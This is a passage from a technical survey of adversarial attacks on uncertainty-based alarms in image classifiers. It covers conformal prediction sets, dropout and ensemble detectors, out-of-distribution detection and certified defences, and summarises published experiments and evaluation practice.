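- **Calibration.** Did the evaluators set the conformal threshold and the alarm level on clean images, and use the same values for clean and attacked test images?
- **Rates.** What is the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, for each attack and budget? An attacker will choose the attack with the lowest detection rate, so an average over attacks is too optimistic.
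- **Sample size.** How many clean images support the false-alarm rate?
- **Failed attacks.** Do the attacked images include some that the classifier still gets right, or some that it already got wrong?
- **Noise.** How often does the alarm fire on random noise of the same size?
- **Mix.** What share of the test images did the evaluators attack, and what would the precision be at the share expected in use?
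- **Training.** Did the detector learn from the same attack that the test uses?
- **Ties and empty sets.** If the signal is set size, how does the AUROC count ties, and does size zero raise the alarm?
- **Attacker.** Did anyone try an attack designed to keep the uncertainty measure low?

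## Testing with attacks aimed at the uncertainty estimate

A detector that catches FGSM attacks may still miss attacks by someone who knows about the detector. FGSM is designed only to change the label, so any change in uncertainty is a side effect.

A detector that does well against FGSM may do much worse against a stronger attack, even one that ignores the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detectors from seven papers. One used the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier and caught 99% of images from FGSM and JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and falsely flagged 28% of clean images. Two other detectors, trained to recognize attacked images, caught nearly all FGSM and JSMA images. On CIFAR-10, these detectors had to flag 40% of clean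 images to catch 70% of the Carlini-Wagner ones.

### Two opposite goals

An attacker can push the uncertainty in either direction. An *overconfidence attack* lowers it so that no alarm sounds. An *underconfidence attack* raises it on images the model handles well, so that operators have to review images for no good reason. If the operators respond by raising the alarm level, real attacks get through more easily. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, write both goals as one problem. For an image x, a change δ and an uncertainty measure U, the attacker solves

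$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \gamma\,U(x+\delta),$$

with γ = 1 for overconfidence and γ = −1 for underconfidence.

This formula doesn't depend on whether the label is right. It describes an attacker who wants to mislead a person reading the uncertainty, such as a doctor deciding which scans to check. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) also describes an earlier attack by Galil and El-Yaniv that raises confidence in wrong answers and lowers it in right ones, without changing any label. The attacker has to know which answers are right to do this.

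An alarm for adversarial images faces an attacker who needs a wrong label as well as low uncertainty. An evaluator can write that goal as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ L(x+\delta,t)+\lambda\max\big(U(x+\delta)-u^*,\,0\big),$$

where L is the loss for a chosen wrong label t, u* is the alarm level and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is zero once the uncertainty is below the alarm level, so the attack does not waste effort lowering it further. If the defender also flags unusually low uncertainty, the evaluator can add a second penalty for going too low.

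Gradient attacks need a smooth objective, and set size changes in jumps. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* uses a smooth substitute, which for THR with a minimum probability m becomes

$$S_T(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma\!\left(\frac{p_k(x)-m}{T}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Each label adds nearly one to the sum if its probability is well above m and nearly zero if it is well below. As the temperature T approaches zero, the sum approaches the set size.

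Minimising this sum is a poor way to avoid an alarm, because it can produce an empty set, which may itself raise the alarm. The attacker wants a set containing only one label, a wrong one. With m = 0.2, any wrong label with a probability above 0.8 produces such a set, because no other label can then reach 0.2. With the APS variant and a cumulative threshold of 0.90, the wrong label needs a probability of at least 0.90. In both cases, the attacker can ignore the sum and raise the probability of one wrong label, which also lowers the entropy.

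| Goal | Signal | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, no alarm | Set size, entropy or maximum softmax probability | −log p_t |
| Wrong label, no alarm | Disagreement between sampled models | Average of −log p_t over the models |
| Needless alarm | Entropy | −(1/K) Σ log p_k |
| Needless alarm | Set size | −S_T |

The third quantity is lowest when every label has the same probability. That is the right target for entropy but not for every prediction set. For example, if a ten-class model gives every label a probability of 0.1 and m = 0.2, THR gives an empty set. The largest possible set has five labels, each with a probability of 0.2.

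### The dropout detector of 2017

Much of the current practice in testing detectors goes back to Carlini and Wagner's attack on the dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues. The detector ran each image through the network 30 times with dropout on and flagged it if the variances of the class probabilities summed to more than 0.02. On MNIST, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images with a false-alarm rate below 1%. (Ledda and colleagues (2023) give this figure for CIFAR-10, but in the original paper it is for MNIST.) Against the unadapted Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught 75% of images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

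Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack treated "adversarial" as an extra class. They gave this class the highest score exactly when the variance exceeded 0.02, then searched for images to which the combined model would assign a chosen wrong label. The detector still caught 60% of these images.

Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's partial failure to a numerical problem. They had computed the variance from softmax probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, while the rest of their objective used logits. No single weight could balance the two, so gradient descent rarely found a good image. An evaluator who hadn't looked for the cause could have reported that the detector partly withstood an adaptive attack.

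Their second attack never computes the variance. It fixes K random dropout patterns in advance, which gives K ordinary networks, and looks for a small change that makes all of them choose the same wrong label:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_{j,i}(x+\delta)-Z_{j,t}(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

Z_{j,i} is the logit of label i in network j. The sum stops falling once the logit of t exceeds every other logit by at least κ in every network. If enough sampled networks classify the image as t, networks with new dropout patterns probably will too, and the variance stays low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

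That success rate was measured without a fixed perturbation budget, because the attack searches for the smallest change that works, however large. On MNIST, the average Euclidean distance from the original rose from 2.05 without the detector to 3.68 with it, which made the changes almost visible. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but people could not see the change. A distance of 1.1 is below the 1.74 that a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 allows.

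Of the ten detectors, five gave no added protection against adaptive attacks, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only detector they had not completely broken, and called randomization the most promising direction for future work. Feinman and colleagues' other measure, an estimate of how close an image's features are to those of training images, did much worse. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image scored as more typical than its original 80% of the time, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

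### Attacks on dropout and ensembles

Six years later, Ledda and colleagues attacked several uncertainty measures on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They considered both directions in theory but tested only overconfidence. Each attack used PGD with 150 steps and, for dropout, 30 random patterns per step. They then measured the uncertainty with 100 patterns. They compared three objectives:

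- The minimum variance attack lowers the variance between the sampled outputs directly.
- The stabilizing attack raises the average probability of whichever label is already on top.
- The auto-target attack raises the average probability of the most likely wrong label.

The stabilizing attack lowered variance and entropy the most, although its objective has no term for either. It and the minimum variance attack left accuracy unchanged, so they produced correct answers with too little uncertainty. Only the auto-target attack is designed to produce a wrong label, so it is the relevant test for an alarm against adversarial images. It lowered uncertainty more slowly at first but also reduced it at larger budgets, though for some models less than the stabilizing attack did.

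The slow start has the same cause as the wide region in the three-class example. As the image moves towards the decision boundary, the sampled models begin to disagree and the variance rises. Once the wrong label has a clear lead, the variance falls again. Many attack programs keep the first image that fools the classifier, which may be close to the point of greatest uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues found that the choice of which image to keep matters a great deal, and that uncertainty falls steadily if the program always keeps the image with the lowest uncertainty so far. To test an alarm, the program should keep the least uncertain image among those with a wrong label.

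Deep ensembles were the easiest to attack, despite their reputation for good uncertainty estimates. At 8/255, the attacks reduced the variance of a five-network ensemble to around 0.000001. The variance of a network trained with dropout started at a similar level but fell only to around 0.0001. One likely reason is that the attacker can compute exact gradients for all five networks, while dropout uses new random patterns when the defender checks the image. Ledda and colleagues suggest that larger ensembles, which need more computation, could be more robust, but they did not test this.

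They also attacked DUQ, a network that stores a typical feature vector for each class and measures uncertainty by the distance from an image's features to the nearest stored vector. Moving the features close to a wrong class's vector changes the label and lowers the uncertainty, so the attacker's two goals don't conflict. DUQ needs only one run per image, which saves time for both the attacker and the defender.

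### Does adversarial training help?

None of these models had adversarial training. In their 2024 follow-up, Ledda and colleagues attacked the entropy of 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They ran an overconfidence attack and an underconfidence attack on 8,000 images from each dataset, using PGD with 150 steps and a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. An image's *uncertainty span* is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy they reached for it, so a smaller span means the attacker has less control.

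| Model | Accuracy under standard attacks | Average span in nats | Span as a share of maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smallest reliable span | 52.48% | 0.335 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, highest accuracy under attack | 71.07% | 0.368 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, largest span | 63.89% | 0.920 | 40% |
| ImageNet, smallest span | 58.48% | 1.348 | 20% |
| ImageNet, largest span | 29.22% | 2.272 | 33% |

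The table leaves out another CIFAR-10 model, which had a span of only 0.149. Ledda and colleagues consider that figure unreliable because the model's design hides useful gradients from the attacker.

Attackers could still move the entropy of every model, but not over its whole possible range. A model's accuracy under standard attacks was a poor guide to its entropy span. Of the 15 CIFAR-10 models, the one with the smallest reliable span ranked 13th for accuracy under attack, and the one with the largest span ranked eighth.

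Ledda and colleagues use a two-class model to explain why adversarial training helps a classifier resist overconfidence attacks. If the true probability of a class is z and the attacker can shift the output by β, adversarial training leads to a predicted probability of z − β(2z − 1). With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the classifier outputs 0.74, and its entropy on the clean image is 0.57 nats instead of 0.33. An overconfidence attack must therefore lower the entropy by more to reach the same level of confidence. The argument assumes two classes and perfectly completed training.

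Higher entropy on clean images also makes it harder for an alarm to distinguish them from attacked ones. The span includes both right and wrong labels, so it does not give a detection rate. Ledda and colleagues did not run the same test on undefended models, so the evidence that adversarial training helps depends on a comparison with their earlier experiments.

### Attacks on Bayesian models

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed two kinds of attack on such models. One moves an average output towards a chosen value. The other moves the whole predicted distribution towards a target distribution π_A by solving

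$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,p(y\mid x+\delta)\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If π_A gives every label the same probability, this is the same problem as minimising −(1/K) Σ log p_k. If π_A gives one label all the probability, it is the same as minimising −log p_t.

Researchers trained a small network, with two hidden layers of ten units, on MNIST digits. Without an attack, its predictions had low entropy on the digits and high entropy on images from notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J. The researchers then altered the images to raise the entropy on digits and lower it on letters. A Euclidean budget of 0.5 made entropy nearly useless for telling the two apart. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, that budget changes each pixel by less than five grey levels out of 255.

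Raising entropy was easier than lowering it, which suggests that an attacker may find it easier to cause false alarms in this kind of model than to suppress real ones. But the network was tiny, and lowering a letter's entropy does not require changing its label, so the budget of 0.5 is not comparable with the distance of 3.68 that Carlini and Wagner needed to change a digit's label while keeping the dropout variance low.

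### OPSA and the size of the prediction set

The Optimal Size Attack (OPSA), from *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, aims at prediction sets directly. It maximises the smooth count from above, but uses logits and replaces the fixed threshold with the true label's own logit:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma\!\left(\frac{f_k(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)}{T}\right).$$

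The attacker does not need to know α or the calibrated threshold. At a low temperature, the sum counts the labels that score higher than the true one, plus one half for the true label. OPSA therefore pushes the true label down the ranking, so a prediction set needs more labels to include it.

An attack can raise OPSA's objective without enlarging the set that a fixed threshold produces. Suppose a ten-class model gives one wrong label a probability of 0.90, eight other wrong labels 0.012 each and the true label 0.004. With T = 1, OPSA's objective is about 7.5 out of a maximum of 9.5, but THR with a minimum probability of 0.2 gives a set containing only one label, which is wrong. An attack that succeeds by OPSA's own measure could therefore fail to trigger an alarm based on wide sets.

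The experiments used a budget of 8/255 and a coverage target of 90%. The table gives the average set size on mini-ImageNet for a ResNet-50 with five kinds of adversarial training. APGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size.

| Test images | FGSM training | PGD training | TRADES | MART | OPSA training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.52 | 56.63 | 10.91 | 11.30 | 17.02 |
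| FGSM | 49.49 | 36.26 | 38.66 | 26.37 | 26.31 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 52.59 | 39.63 | 43.19 | 30.48 | 27.39 |
| Square Attack | 50.24 | 56.79 | 21.59 | 14.45 | 21.75 |
| APGD, 100 steps | 51.37 | 56.79 | 25.70 | 16.24 | 22.61 |
| OPSA, 10 steps | 53.42 | 40.00 | 44.12 | 30.84 | 27.55 |

The PGD-trained model's prediction sets seem to shrink under attack, from 56.63 labels on clean images to 36.26 under FGSM. A deployed alarm with one threshold might not show this, because each row almost certainly has its own threshold, calibrated on images with the same attack, or on clean images for the first row. The paper does not give the calibration row by row, but it reports that the experiments attacked both the calibration and the test images, and that coverage stayed between 88.8% and 91.3% for every model and attack. A single threshold would be unlikely to keep coverage so steady while set sizes changed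 so much.

The 56.63 labels also suggest that the PGD-trained model had failed on clean images. All the paper's images came from mini-ImageNet's training split, which usually has 64 classes. A model whose predictions carried no information about the label would need 0.9 × 64 = 57.6 labels to reach 90% coverage, barely more than the PGD-trained model used.

A model trained on attacked images can do better on those than on clean ones. In the paper's CIFAR-100 results, a network trained with an attack called BETA classified 24.24% of FGSM images correctly but only 6.07% of clean images. Its prediction sets averaged 25.71 labels under FGSM and 73.65 on clean images. The same problem probably explains the PGD-trained model's results. It would also explain why Square Attack and APGD gave almost the same set size as clean images, since the standard code for these attacks returns an image unchanged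 if the model already misclassifies it.

OPSA produced larger sets than 40-step PGD for all five models in the table, but always by less than one label. For the PGD-trained model, Square Attack and APGD produced much larger sets than OPSA. These results support OPSA as an efficient way to make prediction sets less informative when the defender recalibrates for the attack. They do not test either goal against an alarm whose threshold is set on clean images.

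### Tramèr's argument

Adaptive attacks break detectors one at a time, so they don't settle whether a better detector would survive. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Florian Tramèr, 2022) gives a general reason to doubt that one would, by proving that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2.

Suppose a system either labels an image or rejects it. For 95% of images, it labels the clean image correctly, and for every change of up to ε it either rejects the image or still gives the right label. Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects:

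1. Take an input z, which may be an attacked version of a clean image x, at most ε/2 away from it.
2. Search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts.
3. Output the system's label for that image.

The search always finds an accepted image, because the system accepts x, which is within ε/2 of z. Any other accepted image the search could find is also within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x, so the system labels it correctly. The new classifier is therefore right on at least the same 95% of images under any attack of up to ε/2.

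This gives a quick check on published claims. A detector that met the 95% standard at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier with 95% accuracy under attack at 8/255. The best of the 15 CIFAR-10 models that Ledda and colleagues tested reached 71.07%. Tramèr applied this check to published detectors and found that most of their claims implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. More likely, the evaluations had missed successful attacks.

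The proof also works in the other direction. Given a classifier robust to ε/2, a detector can reject any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. If an attacked image is within ε of the original, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, and the classifier labels that point correctly. The detector therefore either rejects the attacked image or gives it the right label. In principle, rejecting images can double the size of the perturbation a system withstands.

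The argument does not rule out a fast robust detector, even if no fast robust classifier exists, because searching every image within ε/2 is far too slow in practice. The proof requires robustness to every change within the budget, so it does not apply to a detector that only makes successful changes hard to find. It also assumes a system that judges one image at a time with fixed outputs, which excludes tests on a window of images, such as USAD.

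### The case for detection

Defenders of detection can reply that a detector is useful if it makes attacks harder, even if a determined attacker can get through. The best evidence for this comes from the dropout detector, which forced the attacker to make a change five times as large on CIFAR-10. Many attacks would fail if the application limited the attacker to smaller changes. The attack by Ledda and colleagues also needs up to 4,500 gradient computations per image (150 steps with 30 dropout patterns each), while FGSM needs one.

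The extra computation is less of an obstacle when the model has no random parts. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* reports a timing test on CIFAR-100 images with an FGSM-trained model. OPSA, which targets the uncertainty estimate, took 25.9 seconds, compared with 18.5 for FGSM and 1,596 for AutoAttack, neither of which targets it.

Real attackers may also lack access to the model. Carlini and Wagner tested this by giving the attacker a dropout network trained on different data. On MNIST, 90% of the resulting images also fooled the defender's network, and 98% did when the attacker accepted a 15% larger change. The attack transferred well to an unknown network because it already had to work for unknown dropout patterns. In a regression task on wine quality, Arce and colleagues similarly found that an attacker who knew the training data but not the network's design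 did almost as well as one who knew everything. Keeping the model secret gave little protection in either test, although both attackers knew what kind of defence they faced.

Combining several signals should help more, because the attacker has to evade all of them with one image. But each signal adds false alarms. A system with five signals can keep its overall false-alarm rate at or below 1% by limiting each signal to 0.2%, but this makes each one easier to evade. Carlini and Wagner found a high false-alarm rate in a detector that rejected an image if any of several layers looked abnormal. Its first stage flagged 37% of clean MNIST images, and the full detector flagged 92%. A fair test of a combined alarm first fixes the overall false-alarm rate, then runs an attack that includes a penalty for every signal.

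## Inputs from outside the training distribution

A deployed classifier also receives *out-of-distribution* inputs, called unfamiliar images below. These are images of a kind its training data did not represent, such as photographs of a new type of object or from a different camera, and nobody has altered them to make the model confidently wrong. Often none of the model's labels is right for an unfamiliar image, whereas "cat" is still the right label for an attacked photograph of a cat.

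Coverage has no meaning when an input belongs to none of the classifier's classes. If a classifier of cats, dogs and foxes receives a brain scan, no prediction set can contain the true label. The most useful output is a very large set or an empty one, because the user can take either as a warning, while a single label would be misleading.

Some inputs from outside the training distribution still have a correct label. Hechtlinger and colleagues trained a network to classify gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and it reached 96.3% accuracy on held-out images. On IMDB-Wiki, a collection with more varied poses, accuracy fell to 57.7%. An evaluator can still measure coverage on such inputs, but split conformal prediction does not guarantee it, because the new images are not exchangeable with the calibration images.

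### What decides the size of the set

As with attacked images, a nearly uniform softmax output gives a nearly full set under APS and usually an empty one under THR, while a confident output gives a single label under both. The softmax output only compares the labels with one another, so it can be confident about an image that fits none of them. Hechtlinger and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

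$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}.$$

Here p(x | y) is the density of image x within class y, which is high for typical members of the class. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and an image has a density of 10⁻²⁰ among cats and 10⁻²³ among dogs. The image is extremely unusual for either class, but the probability that it is a cat is still 0.999, because dividing by p(x) removes the information that both densities are tiny.

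Hechtlinger and colleagues ran Inception-v4, a network trained on ImageNet, on 11 paintings by Jackson Pollock. For seven of them, it gave a probability above 0.5 to a label such as "coil", "ant" or "poncho". THR with a minimum probability of 0.5 would give each of these a set with one label, so an alarm based on wide or empty sets would miss them.

### Adjusting the score with energy

Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, try to recover the missing information from the logits. They give an example of two CIFAR-100 images with maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998. The network classified one correctly, but ranked the true label of the other 27th. Sets based on the softmax output would be small for both images. The logits differed much more, which the authors measure with the *Helmholtz free energy*:

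$$F(x)=-\tau\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)/\tau},$$

where f_k is the logit of label k and τ is a temperature. The negative energy, −F, was 32.49 for the image the network got right and 14.08 for the other. A high value means that at least one logit is large, which Akhavan Attar and colleagues interpret as a sign that the image is familiar.

Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax output. Logits of (3, 1, 0) and (13, 11, 10) both give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, but with τ = 1 their negative energies are 3.17 and 13.17.

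The correction multiplies an ordinary nonconformity score by

$$G(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta F(x)}\big),$$

where β controls the shape of the function. For large negative energies, G is almost equal to −F. Multiplying the score by G has the same effect as dividing the threshold by G, so each image gets its own threshold, q/G(x). With β = 1 and an assumed q of 12, the thresholds are 3.7 for the logits (3, 1, 0) and 0.91 for (13, 11, 10). The APS scores of the three labels, without randomization, are 0.84, 0.96 and 1.00 in both cases. The image with the lower logits therefore gets all three labels, and the other gets one. Coverage on familiar images keeps its guarantee, because the product is simply another nonconformity score.

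Akhavan Attar and colleagues calibrated a ResNet-56 on clean CIFAR-100 images and tested it on Places365, a dataset of photographs of places. The table gives average set sizes for a target coverage of 90%. The SAPS score keeps only the highest softmax probability and replaces the others with a penalty based on rank.

| Score | CIFAR-100, ordinary | Places365, ordinary | CIFAR-100, with energy | Places365, with energy |
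|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 3.17 | 6.18 | 3.16 | 86.76 |
| RAPS | 3.13 | 3.70 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| SAPS | 2.87 | 3.78 | 2.87 | 5.55 |

Without the correction, unfamiliar images got somewhat larger sets, but the average RAPS set grew by only 0.57 labels. With the correction, the average APS set for unfamiliar images included most of the 100 classes. An APS score cannot exceed one, so every label enters the set once an image's threshold reaches one. The RAPS and SAPS sets grew far less, probably because their rank penalties keep low-ranked labels out, which left little of the size increase that an alarm could use.

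Each pair of averages comes from one threshold set on clean familiar images, as in a deployed alarm. For APS with energy, the averages alone give limits on how well the alarm would work. An alarm triggered by sets of 32 or more labels would have a false-alarm rate of at most 9.9%, because familiar images average 3.16 labels. It would catch at least 80.8% of the Places365 images, because they average 86.76 labels out of a possible 100. The averages for RAPS and SAPS are too close together to give a useful limit of this kind.

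The test could also understate how well the alarm works. Places365 contains castles, bridges and skyscrapers, which are CIFAR-100 classes, so some of the supposedly unfamiliar images have a correct label.

On familiar data, the correction mattered mainly at high coverage. With a 99% target, it reduced the average APS set from 39.08 labels to 32.93 on ImageNet and from 46.81 to 40.73 for a network trained on Places365. With a 90% target on ImageNet, the average rose from 1.60 to 1.66. Akhavan Attar and colleagues also found that images from classes with few training examples have lower negative energy. The correction gives these images larger sets, which helps coverage, but an alarm would also flag rare but legitimate objects more often than common ones.

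Energy is less promising against attacks. In the earlier three-class example, the negative energy is 3.17 for the clean image, 2.76 after 2 units of attack, 3.17 after 4 and 5.01 after 8. A strong attack raises the logit of the wrong label, so the attacked image seems more familiar than the original. The correction then lowers the threshold and can make the prediction set even smaller.

### Sets built from class densities

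Hechtlinger and colleagues avoid dividing by p(x). For each class, they estimate the density p(x | y) and set a minimum density that a fraction 1 − α of held-out images from that class reach. The prediction set includes every label whose minimum the image's density for that class reaches. The set can therefore contain several labels if the image resembles several classes, or be empty if it resembles none. In the cat and dog example, the set would be empty if both minimums were above 10⁻²⁰.

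Estimating a density over millions of possible pixel patterns is impractical, so they used 2,048 features from a network trained on ImageNet and estimated a density for each of the 1,000 classes from that class's training images. The prediction set still depends on a neural network, so an attack that changes the features can change the densities.

With α = 0.01, the method gave an empty set for all 100 images of random noise. This is a good result, because a method that meets its 99% coverage target gives an empty set for at most 1% of familiar images. But noise is easy to recognize. The method also gave empty sets for all 11 Pollock paintings, but with α = 0.5. At that setting, about 25% of ordinary ImageNet images also got an empty set, which would be far too many false alarms for most uses.

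They also attacked 200 images that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. They used FGSM and DeepFool as untargeted attacks. DeepFool searches for a small change that moves an image across the decision boundary. They used PGD and L-BFGS-B, an older optimisation method, to target a randomly chosen wrong label. The table gives the share of prediction sets that contained the true label and the share that contained the wrong label the attack produced.

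| Attack | True label, 50% target | Wrong label, 50% target | True label, 75% target | Wrong label, 75% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 51.0% | 38.5% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 37.5% | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| L-BFGS-B, targeted | 0.0% | 1.5% | 8.0% | 13.5% |
| PGD, targeted | 10.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% | 25.5% |

Under FGSM and DeepFool, coverage stayed close to its target, but the sets often included the wrong label too. With the 75% target, an alarm triggered by empty sets could catch at most 25% of the FGSM images, because the other 75% had a set containing the true label. The same reasoning gives a maximum of 57% for PGD and 86.5% for L-BFGS-B. Hechtlinger and colleagues explain that the untargeted attacks make the smallest change that causes an error, while attacks that target a random label need a larger one. The larger change moves the image away from every class, so most of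 the sets are empty.

None of these attacks targeted the densities. An attacker who knows about the densities can try to move an image's features into a dense region of the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner's results for another density-based detector suggest that this could work.

Novello and colleagues built prediction sets from scores designed to detect unfamiliar images. One was the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an image's features are from the centre of a class relative to the spread of the training features. On CIFAR-10 with a 99.5% coverage target, sets averaged 1.85 labels with this score and 2.44 with the softmax score. But the method converts the distances into numbers that sum to one over the labels. Like softmax, this discards the overall distance, so an image far from every class can still get a small set.

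### OpenOOD and the conformal AUROC

OpenOOD is a common benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar images. For a network trained on one dataset, it measures how well a detector's score separates that dataset's test images from images in other datasets. In its *near* tests, the unfamiliar images resemble the training data, as CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10. In its *far* tests, they look very different from the training data, as when a network trained on animals and vehicles is shown house numbers.

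In 2024, Novello and colleagues reported results for 18 methods using a ResNet-18. For each test, the table gives the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability, the energy and the best method. The last column gives the best method's *conformal AUROC*, a more conservative figure.

| Training data and test | Maximum softmax | Energy | Best method | Conformal AUROC of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.877 | 0.869 | 0.907 (KNN) | 0.897 |
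| CIFAR-10, far | 0.910 | 0.917 | 0.931 (VIM) | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.804 | 0.808 | 0.810 (MLS) | 0.796 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.776 | 0.797 | 0.823 (KNN) | 0.809 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.833 | 0.826 | 0.837 (TempScale) | 0.822 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.902 | 0.911 | 0.942 (ASH) | 0.931 |

KNN uses the distance to the nearest training images in feature space, and VIM combines features with logits. MLS uses the largest logit, TempScale rescales the logits before computing softmax, and ASH removes or changes some of the network's activations. No method did best on more than two of the six tests, and newer methods may have scored higher since.

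Energy outperformed the maximum softmax probability by at most 0.021 and did worse in two of the near tests. A small change in energy can move an image's APS threshold past one and add dozens of labels at once, so the jump in average set size from 6.18 to 86.76 labels may exaggerate how well the underlying signal separates the two groups.

The conformal AUROC accounts for the uncertainty in false-alarm rates measured on a limited number of familiar test images. Novello and colleagues raise each measured rate so that, with 99% probability, the true rates at all cut-offs are no higher than the corrected ones, and then recompute the area under the curve. The correction makes the reported figure more cautious but, like the conformal p-values described earlier, does not improve the detector.

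The correction lowered the figures in the table by about 0.01 to 0.015, which can be more than the difference between leading methods. In the near test for CIFAR-100, the five best methods were within about 0.006 of one another. Their order could still be real, because all the methods were tested on the same images and some of the sampling error cancels out in a comparison. Testing the differences between methods would be a better way to check the order than correcting each score separately. The correction applies only to the false-alarm rate, so it leaves out the uncertainty from having a limited number of unfamiliar images. On ADBench, a benchmark for anomaly detection with generally smaller test sets, the corrections were larger and varied more.

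### Attacks on detectors of unfamiliar images

An attacker can combine the two problems by altering an unfamiliar image so that it looks familiar, or a familiar one so that it looks strange. Tests on small Bayesian networks with digits and letters have already shown that entropy can be moved in both directions. For a detector with score S, where a higher score means less familiar, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, write a step of PGD, before the projection back into the budget, as

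$$x^{t+1}=x^t+\eta\,c\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x S(x^t)\big),$$

with c = 1 for familiar images and c = −1 for unfamiliar ones.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues ran this kind of attack with a budget of 8/255 in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022). The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, and the AUROCs are averages over eight unfamiliar datasets, including handwritten digits, birds and flowers.

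| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, maximum softmax | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Adversarial training, maximum softmax | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| ALOE, maximum softmax | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
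| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The detector that performed best without an attack had an AUROC of zero when both familiar and unfamiliar images were attacked, so it scored every unfamiliar image as more familiar than every familiar one. Ordinary adversarial training helped only a little, because it uses no unfamiliar images. ALOE includes attacked unfamiliar images in training, but its AUROC was still below 0.5 when both groups were attacked.

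Which column is relevant depends on the attacker's goal. The column for attacked unfamiliar images applies when the attacker wants an unfamiliar image to avoid setting off the alarm. In this case the attacker alters only that image, and the operator has set the cut-off using clean familiar images. The column for attacked familiar images applies when the attacker wants to cause false alarms. Attacks on both groups are harder to defend against because they effectively double the attacker's budget.

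Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose ATD, which uses an adversarially trained network to extract features and another network to generate artificial features of unfamiliar images. A detector learns to tell familiar features from unfamiliar ones, while attacks alter the real images in both groups during training. ATD performed much worse with CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, where attacks on both groups lowered its AUROC from 0.877 to 0.553.

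The attack's target again made a large difference. OSAD, an earlier defence, had an AUROC of 0.813 against attacks meant to change the classifier's label and 0.544 against attacks on the detection score. Its original evaluation had used only attacks on the classifier.

### Certified detection

A guarantee covers every attack within a given perturbation limit, including attacks nobody has tried. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced GOOD, a training method that limits how confident a classifier can become near an unfamiliar image.

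GOOD uses *interval bound propagation*, which replaces each pixel value with the range that the attacker can reach. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b from the inputs a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, and each input can change by up to 0.01. The output is 0.7 on the clean input and stays between 0.67 and 0.73 after any allowed change. Repeating this calculation through all the layers gives ranges for the differences between logits, which in turn give an upper limit on the maximum softmax probability. This limit may be higher than any attack can reach, because the calculation treats the units in a layer as if they could all take their worst values at once.

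During training, GOOD lowers this limit on confidence for 50 million varied images from the internet. Some of them show CIFAR-10 classes, so forcing low confidence on all of them also lowers confidence on CIFAR-10 images. GOOD80 therefore applies the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of internet images with the lowest limits, while GOOD100 applies it to all.

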